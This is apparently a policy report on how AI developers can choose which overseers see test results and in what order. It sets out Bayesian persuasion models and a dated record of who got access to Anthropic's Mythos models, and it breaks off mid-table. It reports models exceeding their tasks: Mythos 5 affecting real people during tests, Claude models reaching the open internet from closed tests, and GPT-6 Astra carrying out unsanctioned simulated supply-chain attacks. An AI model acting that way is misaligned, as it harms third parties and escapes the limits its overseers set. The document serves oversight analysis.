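# How AI developers can choose which overseer sees which test results first, and how disclosure rules can counter it

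## Why it matters who sees an AI developer's test results first

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for dangerous behaviour, and outside bodies use the results to judge whether a model is safe enough. An *overseer* is any such body, whether a state testing institute, a regulator or a private evaluator. Its conclusion on a model is its *verdict*. Some verdicts are legally binding, while others are advice that a government or the developer can ignore. A private evaluator's verdict often has only reputation behind it, but that can matter a good deal if customers, investors and other overseers pay attention.

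The United States has several kinds of overseer. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) examines how California is implementing its statute for frontier developers, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The federal testing centre, CAISSI, is a small division of the Commerce Department. The leading companies voluntarily agreed under President Biden to share details of their models with it, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have also voluntarily agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026.

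A developer that answers to several overseers may control three things, and a rule can address one of them without affecting the other two.

First, developers influence which tests are run, and so choose a large part of the evidence about AI safety. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) goes further, arguing that safety claims for AI still rest entirely on evaluations that companies produce or on outside assessors that companies select. "Entirely" is too strong, since Britain's AI Security Institute tests models itself when it gets access.

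ABC News found that CAISI has stopped publishing its reports, so a foreign institute that wants to know what the American testers learned has to ask them or the developer.

The companies' pledges set no deadline for the new auditors, Stan notes, so an auditor's verdict could arrive well before or well after a state institute's. Governments can also affect which overseer judges first. In September 2026, the White House asked two developers to keep models from Britain's testers, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

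Five terms describe what a developer can do with this control and what rules might do about it.

- *Selective disclosure* is showing a result to one overseer and not to another. A house seller with a report of damp in the cellar shows it to the builder who will price the repair and keeps it from the buyer.
- *Sequencing* is choosing the order in which overseers receive results or give verdicts. A teenager asks the easygoing parent about the party first, then takes that yes to the strict one. Khantadze, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2024), in *Persuasion with Multiple Actions*, have a corporate version, a multinational that faces regulators in several countries one after another.
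- *Forum shopping* is choosing the overseer most likely to give the desired verdict. The owner of a rusty car drives past two garages to reach the one that passes everything.
- *Content parity* is a rule that whatever one overseer is shown, all must be shown. If an applicant for a scholarship sends one member of the panel an extra reference, the secretary forwards it to the rest.
- *Timing parity* is a rule that all overseers receive results together and that none gives a verdict before the others have them. The same secretary sends out every file on Monday morning and accepts no scores until each member has the files.

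### Updating on evidence

How a careful overseer turns a test result into a belief helps explain what a developer gains from choosing who sees which results first. Suppose that half of all new models are safe. Before testing, the overseer gives a new model a 0.5 probability of being safe, called the *prior*. Suppose also that 90% of safe models and 30% of unsafe ones pass a test. Out of 1,000 models, 450 safe ones and 150 unsafe ones pass, so a model that passes is safe with probability 450/600, or 0.75. Of the 400 that fail, 50 are safe, so a model that fails is safe with probability 0.125. Statisticians call these revised probabilities *posteriors* and calculate them with Bayes' rule.

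The overseer ends up at 0.75 six times in ten and at 0.125 four times in ten, so the two posteriors average out to the prior of 0.5. This holds for every test, good or bad, as long as the overseer knows how the test works. A test can therefore spread beliefs out but can't raise them on average, which might suggest that a developer has nothing to gain from designing tests cleverly.

The developer, however, wants approvals, which are yes-or-no decisions. An overseer's *approval threshold* is the lowest probability of a model being safe at which the overseer will approve it. The threshold is 0.8 for an overseer that considers approving an unsafe model four times as bad as approving a safe one is good, because at that probability the expected harm equals the expected benefit. The test above is informative, but it gets the developer no approvals from this overseer, because even a model that passes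 has only a 0.75 probability of being safe.

### Persuading an overseer that makes no mistakes

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked how far someone who designs the evidence can sway a decision-maker who interprets it correctly. Their answer grew into a theory named after the paper. Their example involves a prosecutor and a judge, but it applies to a developer and one overseer with very little change.

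Keep the prior at 0.5 and the threshold at 0.8. Suppose that every unsafe model has exactly one of four faults, all equally common, and that the developer can test for each fault without error. How many should it test for? If it tests for three, all 500 safe models pass, and so do the 125 unsafe models that have the fourth fault. A model that passes is safe with probability 500/625, which is exactly 0.8, and the overseer approves. (By convention in this literature, a decision-maker on the borderline gives the designer the benefit of the doubt. A developer that didn't want to rely on this could make the test very slightly stricter.)

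| Faults tested for | Models that pass, of 1,000 | Chance that a passing model is safe | Models approved | Unsafe models approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Two | 750 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| Three | 625 | 0.80 | 625 | 125 |
| All four | 500 | 1.00 | 500 | 0 |

A test designed to suit the developer leads to approval with probability 5/8, compared with 1/2 for a perfect test. One fifth of the models approved using the developer's test are unsafe.

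No test can give the developer more than a 5/8 chance of approval. The overseer's posteriors must average 0.5, and every approval needs a posterior of at least 0.8. If the probability of approval is *A*, then 0.8 × *A* can be at most 0.5, so *A* is at most 0.625. In general, with a prior *p* below the threshold *t*, the developer's highest possible chance of approval is *p*/*t*. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a judge believes that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts at a posterior of 0.5. The prosecutor can therefore get 0.3/0.5, or 60%, of defendants convicted, even though the judge knows that 70% are innocent.

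The overseer reasons correctly throughout. It knows that the developer left out the fourth fault and why, and it knows that one approval in five will be wrong. But each model that passes is safe with probability 0.8, so by its own standard the overseer should approve it. The developer influenced the overseer's decisions earlier, when it chose which differences between models the evidence would reveal.

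The threshold makes this possible. The overseer would have refused every model without evidence, so a failed test does not hurt the developer, for whom refusal at a posterior of zero is no worse than refusal at 0.5. The developer therefore designs the test so that a failure lowers the posterior as far as possible and a pass raises it only to 0.8, which lets as many models as possible pass. If the prior were already 0.85, the developer would gain nothing from this design and would prefer no test at all.

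The overseer gets 500 approvals right and 125 wrong. By its own weighting, each wrong approval cancels four right ones, so its total is zero, the same as if it had refused everything. The developer has taken all of the value that testing could have had for the overseer.

The overseer could demand stronger evidence. If it could bind itself in advance to a threshold of 0.95, the developer's best test would win about 526 approvals, of which about 26 would be unsafe. But the overseer would have to keep to that threshold even when a result of, say, 0.85 arrives and approving looks like the better choice. A published rule that it can't waive might ensure this. The overseer can also look for the fourth fault itself. Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, describes work by Matyskova on decision-makers who can pay for further information after seeing the designer's evidence.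 The threat of looking further never helps the designer, but it can leave the decision-maker either better or worse off.

### What the theory assumes, and when real testing fits

All of this depends on what economists call the commitment assumption, which is that the developer fixes the design of the test in advance and can't hide or distort the outcome. In Kamenica's account, the designer first chooses the test, the decision-maker then sees which test it chose, and the result arrives last.

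This is a strong assumption, but Kamenica and Gentzkow show that it can be partly relaxed. The developer can withhold a result, provided that the overseer knows which test the developer ran and can verify whatever it reports. The overseer then treats silence as bad news, and the outcomes are the same. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other form of communication with this kind of decision-maker gives the designer a larger gain than their model does. The 5/8 is therefore an upper limit for a developer that faces one overseer who correctly understands the situation.

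Without an accurate picture of the testing, the ceiling no longer holds. Suppose that each unsafe model has an independent one-in-four chance of passing each run. The developer runs the test up to five times and reports the first pass as the only run. About 76% of unsafe models now pass. Out of 1,000 models, the overseer approves about 881, and 43% of those are unsafe. The overseer still calculates a 0.8 probability that a passing model is safe, which would be correct if each model had been tested only once. If it had known about the repeats, it would have calculated 0.57 and refused them all.

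Whether real testing meets the assumption therefore depends mostly on whether the overseer knows what tests took place. Kamenica and Gentzkow list settings where the assumption is a fair approximation, and several have a counterpart in AI:

- A legal duty to disclose. American prosecutors must hand over material evidence that favours the accused, and they will volunteer the rest. For AI, the law would need to compel developers to hand over the results that count against a model.
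- Registration in advance. Major medical journals consider a randomised trial only if its organisers entered it in a public registry before enrolling anyone. A developer could file its test plan with its overseers in the same way.
- A contract, or a reputation that the developer can't afford to lose. An agreement with an external auditor could list the tests and require every outcome.
- Direct observation. An institute that runs the tests itself sees both the design and the result.

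Current American practice only partly fits the commitment assumption. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 but did not disclose the document, the metrics or the start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Federal testers presumably know what the framework contains, but a British institute or a private auditor may not. If they don't, the assumption fails for them even if it holds for federal testers.

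A developer also usually knows a fair amount about its model before any outsider tests it. If it picks the external tests after seeing its internal results, its choice of tests is evidence about the model too. An overseer should then ask why the developer offered this test and not another, and the simple calculation above does not cover this case.

When there are several overseers, what each one knows depends on which channels of communication it can see. *Multi-Channel Bayesian Persuasion* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2022) describes any arrangement with a grid that has a row for each decision-maker, a column for each channel, and a mark wherever a decision-maker can see a channel. Communication is public if every overseer sees every channel, as content parity requires, and private if each overseer has its own channel. The paper proves that private channels are never worse for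 the designer, here the AI developer, than any other arrangement, because the designer can reproduce the others by sending the same message through several channels. Its main theorem also implies that fully public communication is never better for the designer than any alternative, whatever the priors and preferences of those involved.

The same result shows that the designer is restrained when one decision-maker sees everything that another sees. If the overlap is only partial, so that each overseer sees some channels that the other doesn't, the designer can in theory do as well as with wholly private channels. The proof relies on messages that are informative only when combined, much as in cryptography, and it's hard to see a developer doing this with ordinary test reports. Still, two overseers that share half their files shouldn't assume that they have half the protection. Content parity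 also doesn't control which tests the developer runs. If the developer never tests for the fourth fault, every overseer can see the full results and each will still approve the same 125 unsafe models.

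## Find out which overseers receive which results, and when

Nobody can tell whether a developer is practising selective disclosure or sequencing without knowing what each overseer received and when. A *disclosure record* is a table of this information. It gets a new row each time an overseer gains access to a model or its results, loses access or fails to get it. Each row has six entries:

- The overseer's name. "American testers" is too vague, since CAISI, an intelligence agency and a private auditor could each receive different results.
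- The model version. Anthropic went through four versions of its Mythos model between April and November 2026, and a verdict on one may not hold for the next.
- Whether the safeguards were on or off. Safeguards are the filters and training that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. With them on, a test measures what an ordinary user could get out of the model. With them off, it measures what the model can do.
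- What the overseer received, which could be the developer's own results or access to the model for its own tests.
- The dates on which the overseer received this and gave its verdict.
- Any conditions on publication, such as a developer's right to veto or redact the overseer's report.

Unknown entries should be marked "not stated", because readers can easily mistake a blank for "none". The best sources are the overseers' and developers' own publications, but information about refusals often has to come from journalists, since neither side has much reason to announce one.

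### Who received Anthropic's Mythos models

Anthropic gives its Mythos models only to approved organisations and releases a version called Fable to the public. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable. An overseer that has only Fable can therefore test the safeguards but learns much less about the capabilities they block.

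Anthropic announced the first version, Mythos Preview, on 7 April. The company gave access to 12 American technology companies and about 40 other organisations through its Project Glasswing programme, so they could find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had access. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking puzzles. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it did in three of ten attempts.

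European Union bodies had far less information. Politico spoke to eight national cybersecurity agencies, and only Germany's confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Even the German agency had not been able to test the model. The EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose AI models, was also talking to Anthropic, but its director told members of the European Parliament on 6 May that the talks had not led to access, LaCasse writes in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

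In June, Anthropic planned to let ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). On 12 June, the Trump administration barred non-US nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone a day later. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the EU lost its access within days of the offer. The administration lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

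AISI tested Mythos 5 in July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the model had its cyber safeguards disabled and, as was then standard at AISI, had internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, it went beyond the task and took actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI published an incident report on 4 August.

Anthropic released the next version, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September without giving it to AISI first. According to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times reported that comparable American organisations did get access, and that this was the first major model to bypass the institute. That month, after long negotiations, ENISA began testing the older Mythos 5.

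Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed to Bloomberg that the request would apply only until the US government had tested the models. On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (Straits Times, 2026) also carried the story, but neither the White House nor the two companies had responded to it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) includes results from a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, which came out on 9 November.

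| Date (2026) | Overseer | Model | Safeguards | Results or access | Conditions on publication | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | AISI | Mythos Preview | Not stated | Access for its own tests | Not stated | AISI |
| April–May | EU AI Office | Mythos Preview | Does not apply | Talks, no access | Does not apply | LaCasse |
| June | ENISA | Mythos | Not stated | Access offered, then lost | Not stated | Bloomberg Law, Chatham House |
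| July | AISI | Mythos 5 | Cyber safeguards off | Access for its own tests | Not stated | Anthropic |
| September | US bodies, not named | Mythos 5.1 | Not stated | Access | Not stated | TNW |
| September | AISI | Mythos 5.1 | Does not apply | No access before release | Does not apply | TNW |
| September | ENISA | Mythos 5 | Not stated | Access for its own tests | Not stated | TNW |
| By November | AISI | Mythos 5.2 | Not stated | Access before release | Not stated | AISI, December 2026 |

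Of the five rows in which overseers used their access, only one gives the state of the safeguards, and none gives the conditions on publication. AISI published findings on all three versions it tested, so Anthropic evidently didn't forbid publication altogether. But an outsider couldn't tell whether Anthropic had a right to redact or delay the findings.

The model column matters most for ENISA. In September it was testing a model that Anthropic had already replaced, so a European government would have learned little about Mythos 5.1 from a reassuring ENISA verdict. ENISA also has a different kind of access from AISI. Anthropic offered ENISA a place in a programme for organisations that defend their own systems, and a body can use a model to find vulnerabilities in its own network without judging whether the model is safe to release.

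Britain and the United States have avoided some of these gaps by testing together. AISI's dated list of publications includes an April 2024 agreement between the two countries' institutes to test models jointly and share access to them. They ran joint pre-release evaluations of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and of OpenAI's o1 that December. In July 2026 they jointly assessed Kimi K3's cyber capabilities. Overseers that run tests together get the same results from those tests at the same time, without needing a rule to require it.

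### How OpenAI handled GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released its most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, two days after Mythos 5.1. AISI had tested Astra before its release, according to a Cabinet Office statement in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Jones (2026) notes in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that OpenAI rates Astra's cybersecurity capability as "critical". Astra was therefore hardly a safer model to hand over than Mythos 5.1.

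Despite the access, AISI published an evaluation on 28 September that was unfavourable to OpenAI. In simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (which reach victims through software or services they rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. When the evaluation came out, the model had been on sale for more than three weeks, so customers who bought it at launch did so without this finding.

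OpenAI's openness towards AISI may not have lasted the month. On 22 September, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) collected reports that AISI was not going to get any of the three models. Neither company confirmed the reports.

The two developers also dealt differently with the EU. In May, while Anthropic's talks with the AI Office were making no progress, OpenAI wrote to the European Commission to offer access to a new model that could find security weaknesses. LaCasse presents this as OpenAI positioning itself as the alternative to Anthropic. Developers can evidently compete on access, and in this case the competition gave an overseer more access.

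### Why Britain did not get Mythos 5.1

Anthropic has not publicly explained its decision. Four explanations are plausible, and each would leave different evidence behind.

The US government may have told Anthropic to wait. Stan reports that a senior official described American review before sharing as "our policy with every new frontier model", and Anthropic said in its announcement of Mythos 5.1 that it was coordinating with the government to expand access. But the timing is uncertain, because Politico's story appeared more than three weeks after the release and none of the published accounts gives the date of the White House's request. Astra also fits this explanation poorly, because AISI tested it at almost the same time. American testers may have already finished with Astra, or the request may have come later. A dated copy of the request and the dates of the American tests would largely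 settle the question.

Security is another possible reason, whether or not it prompted the government's request. The official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before sharing new models with partners. If so, partners should get access soon after the American review ends. Someone may also have worried about AISI's own testing environment after what happened in July. The timing fits quite well, since AISI published an account of its security improvements on 1 October and the reported reversal came ten days later.

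But concern about AISI's environment should have stopped OpenAI too. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied the July incident for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found similar behaviour in other developers' models. According to TNW, Anthropic published a review in September of four incidents in which Claude models had also reached the open internet from its own supposedly closed tests. Letters setting security conditions for AISI, or an offer to let AISI run its tests on Anthropic's premises, would support this explanation.

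The testers' capacity could explain much of what happened in April. The Decoder argues that the EU lacked a technical counterpart to AISI, which had £100 million in public funding and more than 100 technical staff, and had tested at least 16 models. The AI Office had more than 125 staff but had struggled to recruit. Capacity can't explain what happened in September, when AISI missed out. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, even considers AISI more capable overall than its American counterpart. Testing the capacity explanation for Europe would require knowing what the AI Office asked for in April and whether Anthropic turned it down because the office lacked staff or secure computers.

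Finally, keeping Mythos 5.1 from AISI may have suited Anthropic. AISI had published its report on Mythos 5's misbehaviour only four weeks earlier, so Anthropic may have expected another harsh verdict and gone forum shopping. But after Washington relented, Anthropic published its investigation of the July incident alongside AISI's own on 23 October, and AISI tested Mythos 5.2 before its release. This counts against forum shopping, since a company with that motive should have kept avoiding AISI, but doesn't rule it out. A company might avoid an overseer once and then decide that the publicity isn't worth it. Internal messages in which staff weighed AISI's likely verdict would be direct evidence. Test results that Anthropic held in August and that AISI would probably have reproduced would be weaker evidence.

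Government instruction best explains the autumn record. It accounts for the restriction to American organisations, the reports about both developers' September launches and AISI's return after the reversal. For the spring, weak European capacity and the lack of any legal right to access seem more likely explanations.

Nothing in the public record shows that Anthropic or OpenAI tried to win over one overseer in order to use its approval to persuade the next. AISI's April report would have been poorly suited to that purpose, since it warned that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies on its own. The only documented attempt to set the order in which overseers receive results came from the White House. But the motive makes little difference to an overseer that has to wait. British officials feared that only Washington would review the most advanced models, according to Ruberry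 (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. That could happen without any developer planning it.

### What METR saw and the public did not

METR, a California nonprofit that tests frontier models, publishes the terms on which it sees private evidence. Its reviews of Anthropic therefore include the terms of access, which are missing for the Mythos tests, and show how much withheld material can matter.

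Anthropic claimed in its August 2026 risk report that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the claim for METR using the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models weren't capable enough to do such harm. They gave much less credit to its safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

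An overseer who saw only the public version would therefore have overestimated the monitoring. METR still judged the overall risk to be low after reading the private examples, but the difference will matter more for later models. If the July models were safe mainly because of what they couldn't do, a more capable successor's safety will depend more on monitoring, and the public evidence about monitoring was too favourable.

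Under the terms of this review, Anthropic could veto it or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions. Jurkovic and colleagues made small changes to wording and method after Anthropic's feedback, but changed none of their conclusions.

The same risk report also estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The public version put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the two versions and notes that METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. The versions don't contradict each other, but only someone with the private one would know how close the estimate was to 2. METR's *Review of the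 "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic has since widened METR's access. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff would get nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessors. It also gave up any veto over publication of their risk analysis, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026), by the Japanese journalist 春夏冬. But Anthropic can still redact non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, which Anthropic removed on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers".

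That worry is reasonable when it comes to publication, and METR could still share its main conclusions freely. The worry is a weaker reason to withhold the evidence from a state institute that can keep secrets. Giving one overseer deeper access also widens the gap between it and the others, unless they can see the same material in confidence.

METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any of METR's findings depended on the redacted material. The assessment also lists the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Another overseer can't check the hidden evidence, but knows that it exists and can ask for it. Whoever keeps a disclosure record should copy such statements into its last column.

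These statements vary a good deal between projects. In March, METR (2026) worked from a version of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk that contained five passages missing from the public version. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that the companies had made no redactions important to its conclusions other than those it noted.

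The record should also give the version of each document. In May, METR (2026) published two reviews of an Anthropic report on the risks of automated research, one covering the report as METR first received it and the other expected changes. In the first review, METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a negative answer. METR also wrote that on the report's evidence alone it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own evaluations. An overseer that judged the first version before that evidence appeared could reasonably have reached the opposite conclusion.

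### What the law requires developers to share

Most of the access described so far was voluntary. Several laws now require developers to share some information about their models, but a duty to inform one overseer does not necessarily help the others. The last column of the table below shows whether each law entitles one overseer to what another has seen.

| Law or policy | What developers must share | With whom | Entitled to what another overseer has seen? |
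|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Technical documentation with test results, on request; serious incidents | AI Office and national authorities | In part, if the results are in the developer's documentation |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | A report on each model's risks, including outside evaluators' available reports | AI Office | In part, and only for the AI Office |
| California SB 53 | Summaries of risk assessments; critical safety incidents within 15 days | The public; the state's emergency office | No |
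| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Safety frameworks; critical safety incidents within 72 hours | The public; the state | No |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | The public; the state; an auditor | No |
| US incident reporting, announced October 2026 | Security incidents | Not stated | Not stated |

The EU comes closest to content parity. Under the AI Act, the AI Office can demand a developer's documentation and, if that isn't enough, evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do it. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The Code of Practice, which Anthropic and OpenAI have signed, goes further on outside tests. Signatories' reports to the AI Office should include any available reports from independent evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. This exception could be large, because developers help write their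 confidentiality agreements with evaluators.

The AI Office may learn what a private evaluator found, but neither the evaluator nor AISI gets a right to see the AI Office's findings. A result that an overseer produces but never gives to the developer may also fall outside these duties.

Timing is another weakness, because the Act's duties apply only once a developer places a model on the EU market, which Anthropic had not done with Mythos Preview in April. Laura Caroli, who helped to draft the Act, said this was why the EU was on the sidelines, according to The Decoder. The limit is not entirely clear, since the Commission's guidelines count some internal use as placing a model on the market, for example when it is essential to a service offered in the EU. In May a Commission spokesperson said that the AI Office would ensure it got access to Mythos "if needed" once it had its new powers,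 LaCasse reports. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 the month after those powers took effect, but it had been negotiating with Anthropic since the spring, and nothing published shows that the law was the reason it got access.

California's SB 53, the frontier AI statute that Ziosi examines, relies mainly on publication. Large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, and say how far outside evaluators were involved, by the time they release a new model. Every overseer can read these summaries at the same time, but publication doesn't give them equal access to the underlying results. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, though they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can and keep the full text for five years. An overseer outside California can therefore learn that something is missing, but the statute gives it no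 right to read the redacted text. California may pass incident reports to the federal government but doesn't have to.

The New York and Illinois laws follow a similar pattern. New York's deadline for reporting an incident is 72 hours, much shorter than California's 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A developer could therefore report an incident to New York on the third day and to California on the fifteenth without breaking either law. Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The auditors will be additional overseers, and those with wide access to company files may well find reports written for other overseers. But a requirement to be audited doesn't by itself oblige the developer to hand over those reports, or the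 auditor to pass on what it finds.

President Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents with their models. The Reuters story in The Straits Times gives no recipient or deadline for these reports. An incident report usually reaches an overseer after the model is in use, too late for the overseer to judge whether it should be released.

The main federal measure for testing before release is still voluntary. According to Chatham House, an executive order of 2 June asks companies to submit models for safety testing for 30 days before general release, reportedly reduced from 90 days after lobbying. A developer that complies and gives its model to no one else during that time puts American testers a month ahead of every other overseer, and none of the laws in the table forbids this.

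## Calculate what a developer gains by choosing the order of verdicts

Letting one overseer see test results a month before the others helps a developer only if the order of verdicts affects how many approvals it gets. Khantadze and colleagues worked out when it does, in a 2025 model published in the *Journal of Political Economy*.

Their model has one sender, here the developer, and several receivers, here the overseers. Each overseer wants to know one fact, such as whether an AI model is safe or whether it could help someone build a weapon, and the facts can be related in any way. Each overseer gives one verdict, which depends only on how probable it considers its own fact. The developer values each approval separately and adds up the values. The developer shows every result publicly, so an overseer that judges later knows everything that earlier ones knew. A verdict is final, even if later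 results make the overseer regret it.

Content parity already holds in this model, so whatever the developer gains, it gains from timing.

### Two overseers with the same question

Suppose two overseers both start with a prior probability of 0.5 that a model is safe. The lenient one approves the model if that probability reaches 0.6, and the strict one approves it if the probability reaches 0.8. Khantadze and colleagues use these numbers in one of their examples.

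This example uses 1,200 new models so that all the counts are whole numbers. Of these, 600 are safe. The other 600 each have exactly one of twelve faults, with 50 models for each fault. As in the single-overseer case, the developer chooses which faults to test for, and the tests make no errors.

If the overseers judge together, the developer's best plan is to test for nine faults. All 600 safe models pass, along with the 150 that have one of the other three faults. A model that passes is safe with probability 600/750, or 0.8, and both overseers approve it. Before testing, a model has a 5/8 chance of being approved by each overseer, so the developer can expect 1.25 approvals per model. Testing for only four faults would satisfy just the lenient overseer and bring an average of 0.83 approvals.

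If the developer instead asks the lenient overseer first, the developer tests for four of the nine faults and publishes the results. A thousand models pass, each safe with probability 0.6, and the lenient overseer approves them all. The developer then tests for the other five faults. Another 250 models fail, and the strict overseer approves the remaining 750. The probability of approval is now 5/6 for the lenient overseer and 5/8 for the strict one, which add up to 1.458.

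| Of 1,200 models | Verdicts together | Lenient overseer first |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient overseer approves | 750 | 1,000 |
| of which unsafe | 150 | 400 |
| Strict overseer approves | 750 | 750 |
| of which unsafe | 150 | 150 |
| Approvals per model | 1.25 | 1.458 |

The developer runs the same nine tests in both cases, and both overseers eventually see all the results. The only difference is that the lenient overseer must give its verdict after four tests. This raises its approvals of unsafe models from 1/8 to 1/3 of all cases. After the last five tests, it learns for certain that 250 of the models it approved are unsafe, but by then it can do nothing about them.

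The lenient overseer loses a lot by going first. Its threshold of 0.6 suits an overseer that considers approving an unsafe model 1.5 times as bad as approving a safe one is good. Its total is 600 − 1.5 × 150, or 375, when the two overseers judge together, but 600 − 1.5 × 400, or zero, when it goes first. The strict overseer's total is zero either way. In a joint process, the developer has to produce evidence good enough for the strict overseer, and the lenient one can use that evidence too, which it can't do when it goes first.

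Early access to test results is probably an advantage for an overseer that can take its time. The harm comes from having to give a verdict early.

The developer gains only if it asks the lenient overseer first. If it asks the strict one first, it has to produce a posterior of 0.8 straight away, and the lenient overseer then approves the same 750 models. The average is 1.25, the same as when the overseers judge together. So the White House's request in September for American testers to go first would have helped a developer in this way only if those testers were easier to satisfy than the British ones. Neither country's institute has published a threshold, so it is hard for outsiders to tell which testers are easier to satisfy.

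### Why ordering helps

The function *f*(*x*) is what an overseer's verdict is worth to the developer when the overseer gives the model a probability *x* of being safe. In the example, *f* is 0 below the threshold and 1 from the threshold upwards. The concavification of *f*, written cav *f*(*x*), is the most the developer can get on average from this overseer by designing the evidence, starting from a prior of *x*. On a graph, cav *f* is the lowest curve that never bends upwards and never falls below *f*. For an overseer with threshold *t*, cav *f*(*x*) is *x*/*t* when *x* is below *t*, as in the case of one overseer, and 1 otherwise.

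When two overseers ask the same question, the developer's best average results are as follows.

| Procedure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| A private message to each overseer | cav *f*₁(*x*) + cav *f*₂(*x*) | 1.458 |
| Public results, verdicts together | cav (*f*₁ + *f*₂)(*x*) | 1.25 |
| Public results, overseer 1 first | cav (*f*₁ + cav *f*₂)(*x*) | 1.458 |

With private messages, the developer can persuade each overseer as if the other did not exist. No procedure can beat the resulting sum of payoffs, because none can get more than cav *f* from any one overseer. A single public set of results has to serve for both verdicts, so the second formula applies cav to the two payoffs together. In the third formula, the developer designs the first set of results knowing that it can then get cav *f*₂ from the second overseer, starting from whatever the first set leads everyone to believe.

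Sequencing never hurts the developer, because the developer could always publish everything in the first round and add nothing later. Khantadze and colleagues' main theorem is that the best order gives the developer strictly more than joint verdicts if and only if private messages would also give it more than joint verdicts. This holds for any number of overseers, whether or not their questions differ.

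The proof shows how to find the improvement. If the developer does worse with joint verdicts than with private messages, at least one overseer is getting more or less evidence than the developer would like. The developer can have an overseer that gets too much decide first, using a coarser version of the same results, or have one that gets too little decide last, using extra results that appear after the others have decided. In both cases, the other overseers decide on the same evidence as before, so the developer loses nothing with them. In the example, nine tests are too many for the lenient overseer, which would have approved after four.

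When two overseers have the same question, the developer's gain depends on the gap between their thresholds. If the prior *p* is below both the lenient overseer's threshold *t*₁ and the strict overseer's threshold *t*₂, and *t*₂ is less than twice *t*₁, the developer gains *p*/*t*₁ − *p*/*t*₂ approvals per model. The next table keeps the prior at 0.5 and the strict threshold at 0.8.

| Lenient threshold | Chance that the lenient overseer approves when it goes first | Unsafe models it approves, share of all cases | Developer's gain from ordering |
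|---|---|---|---|
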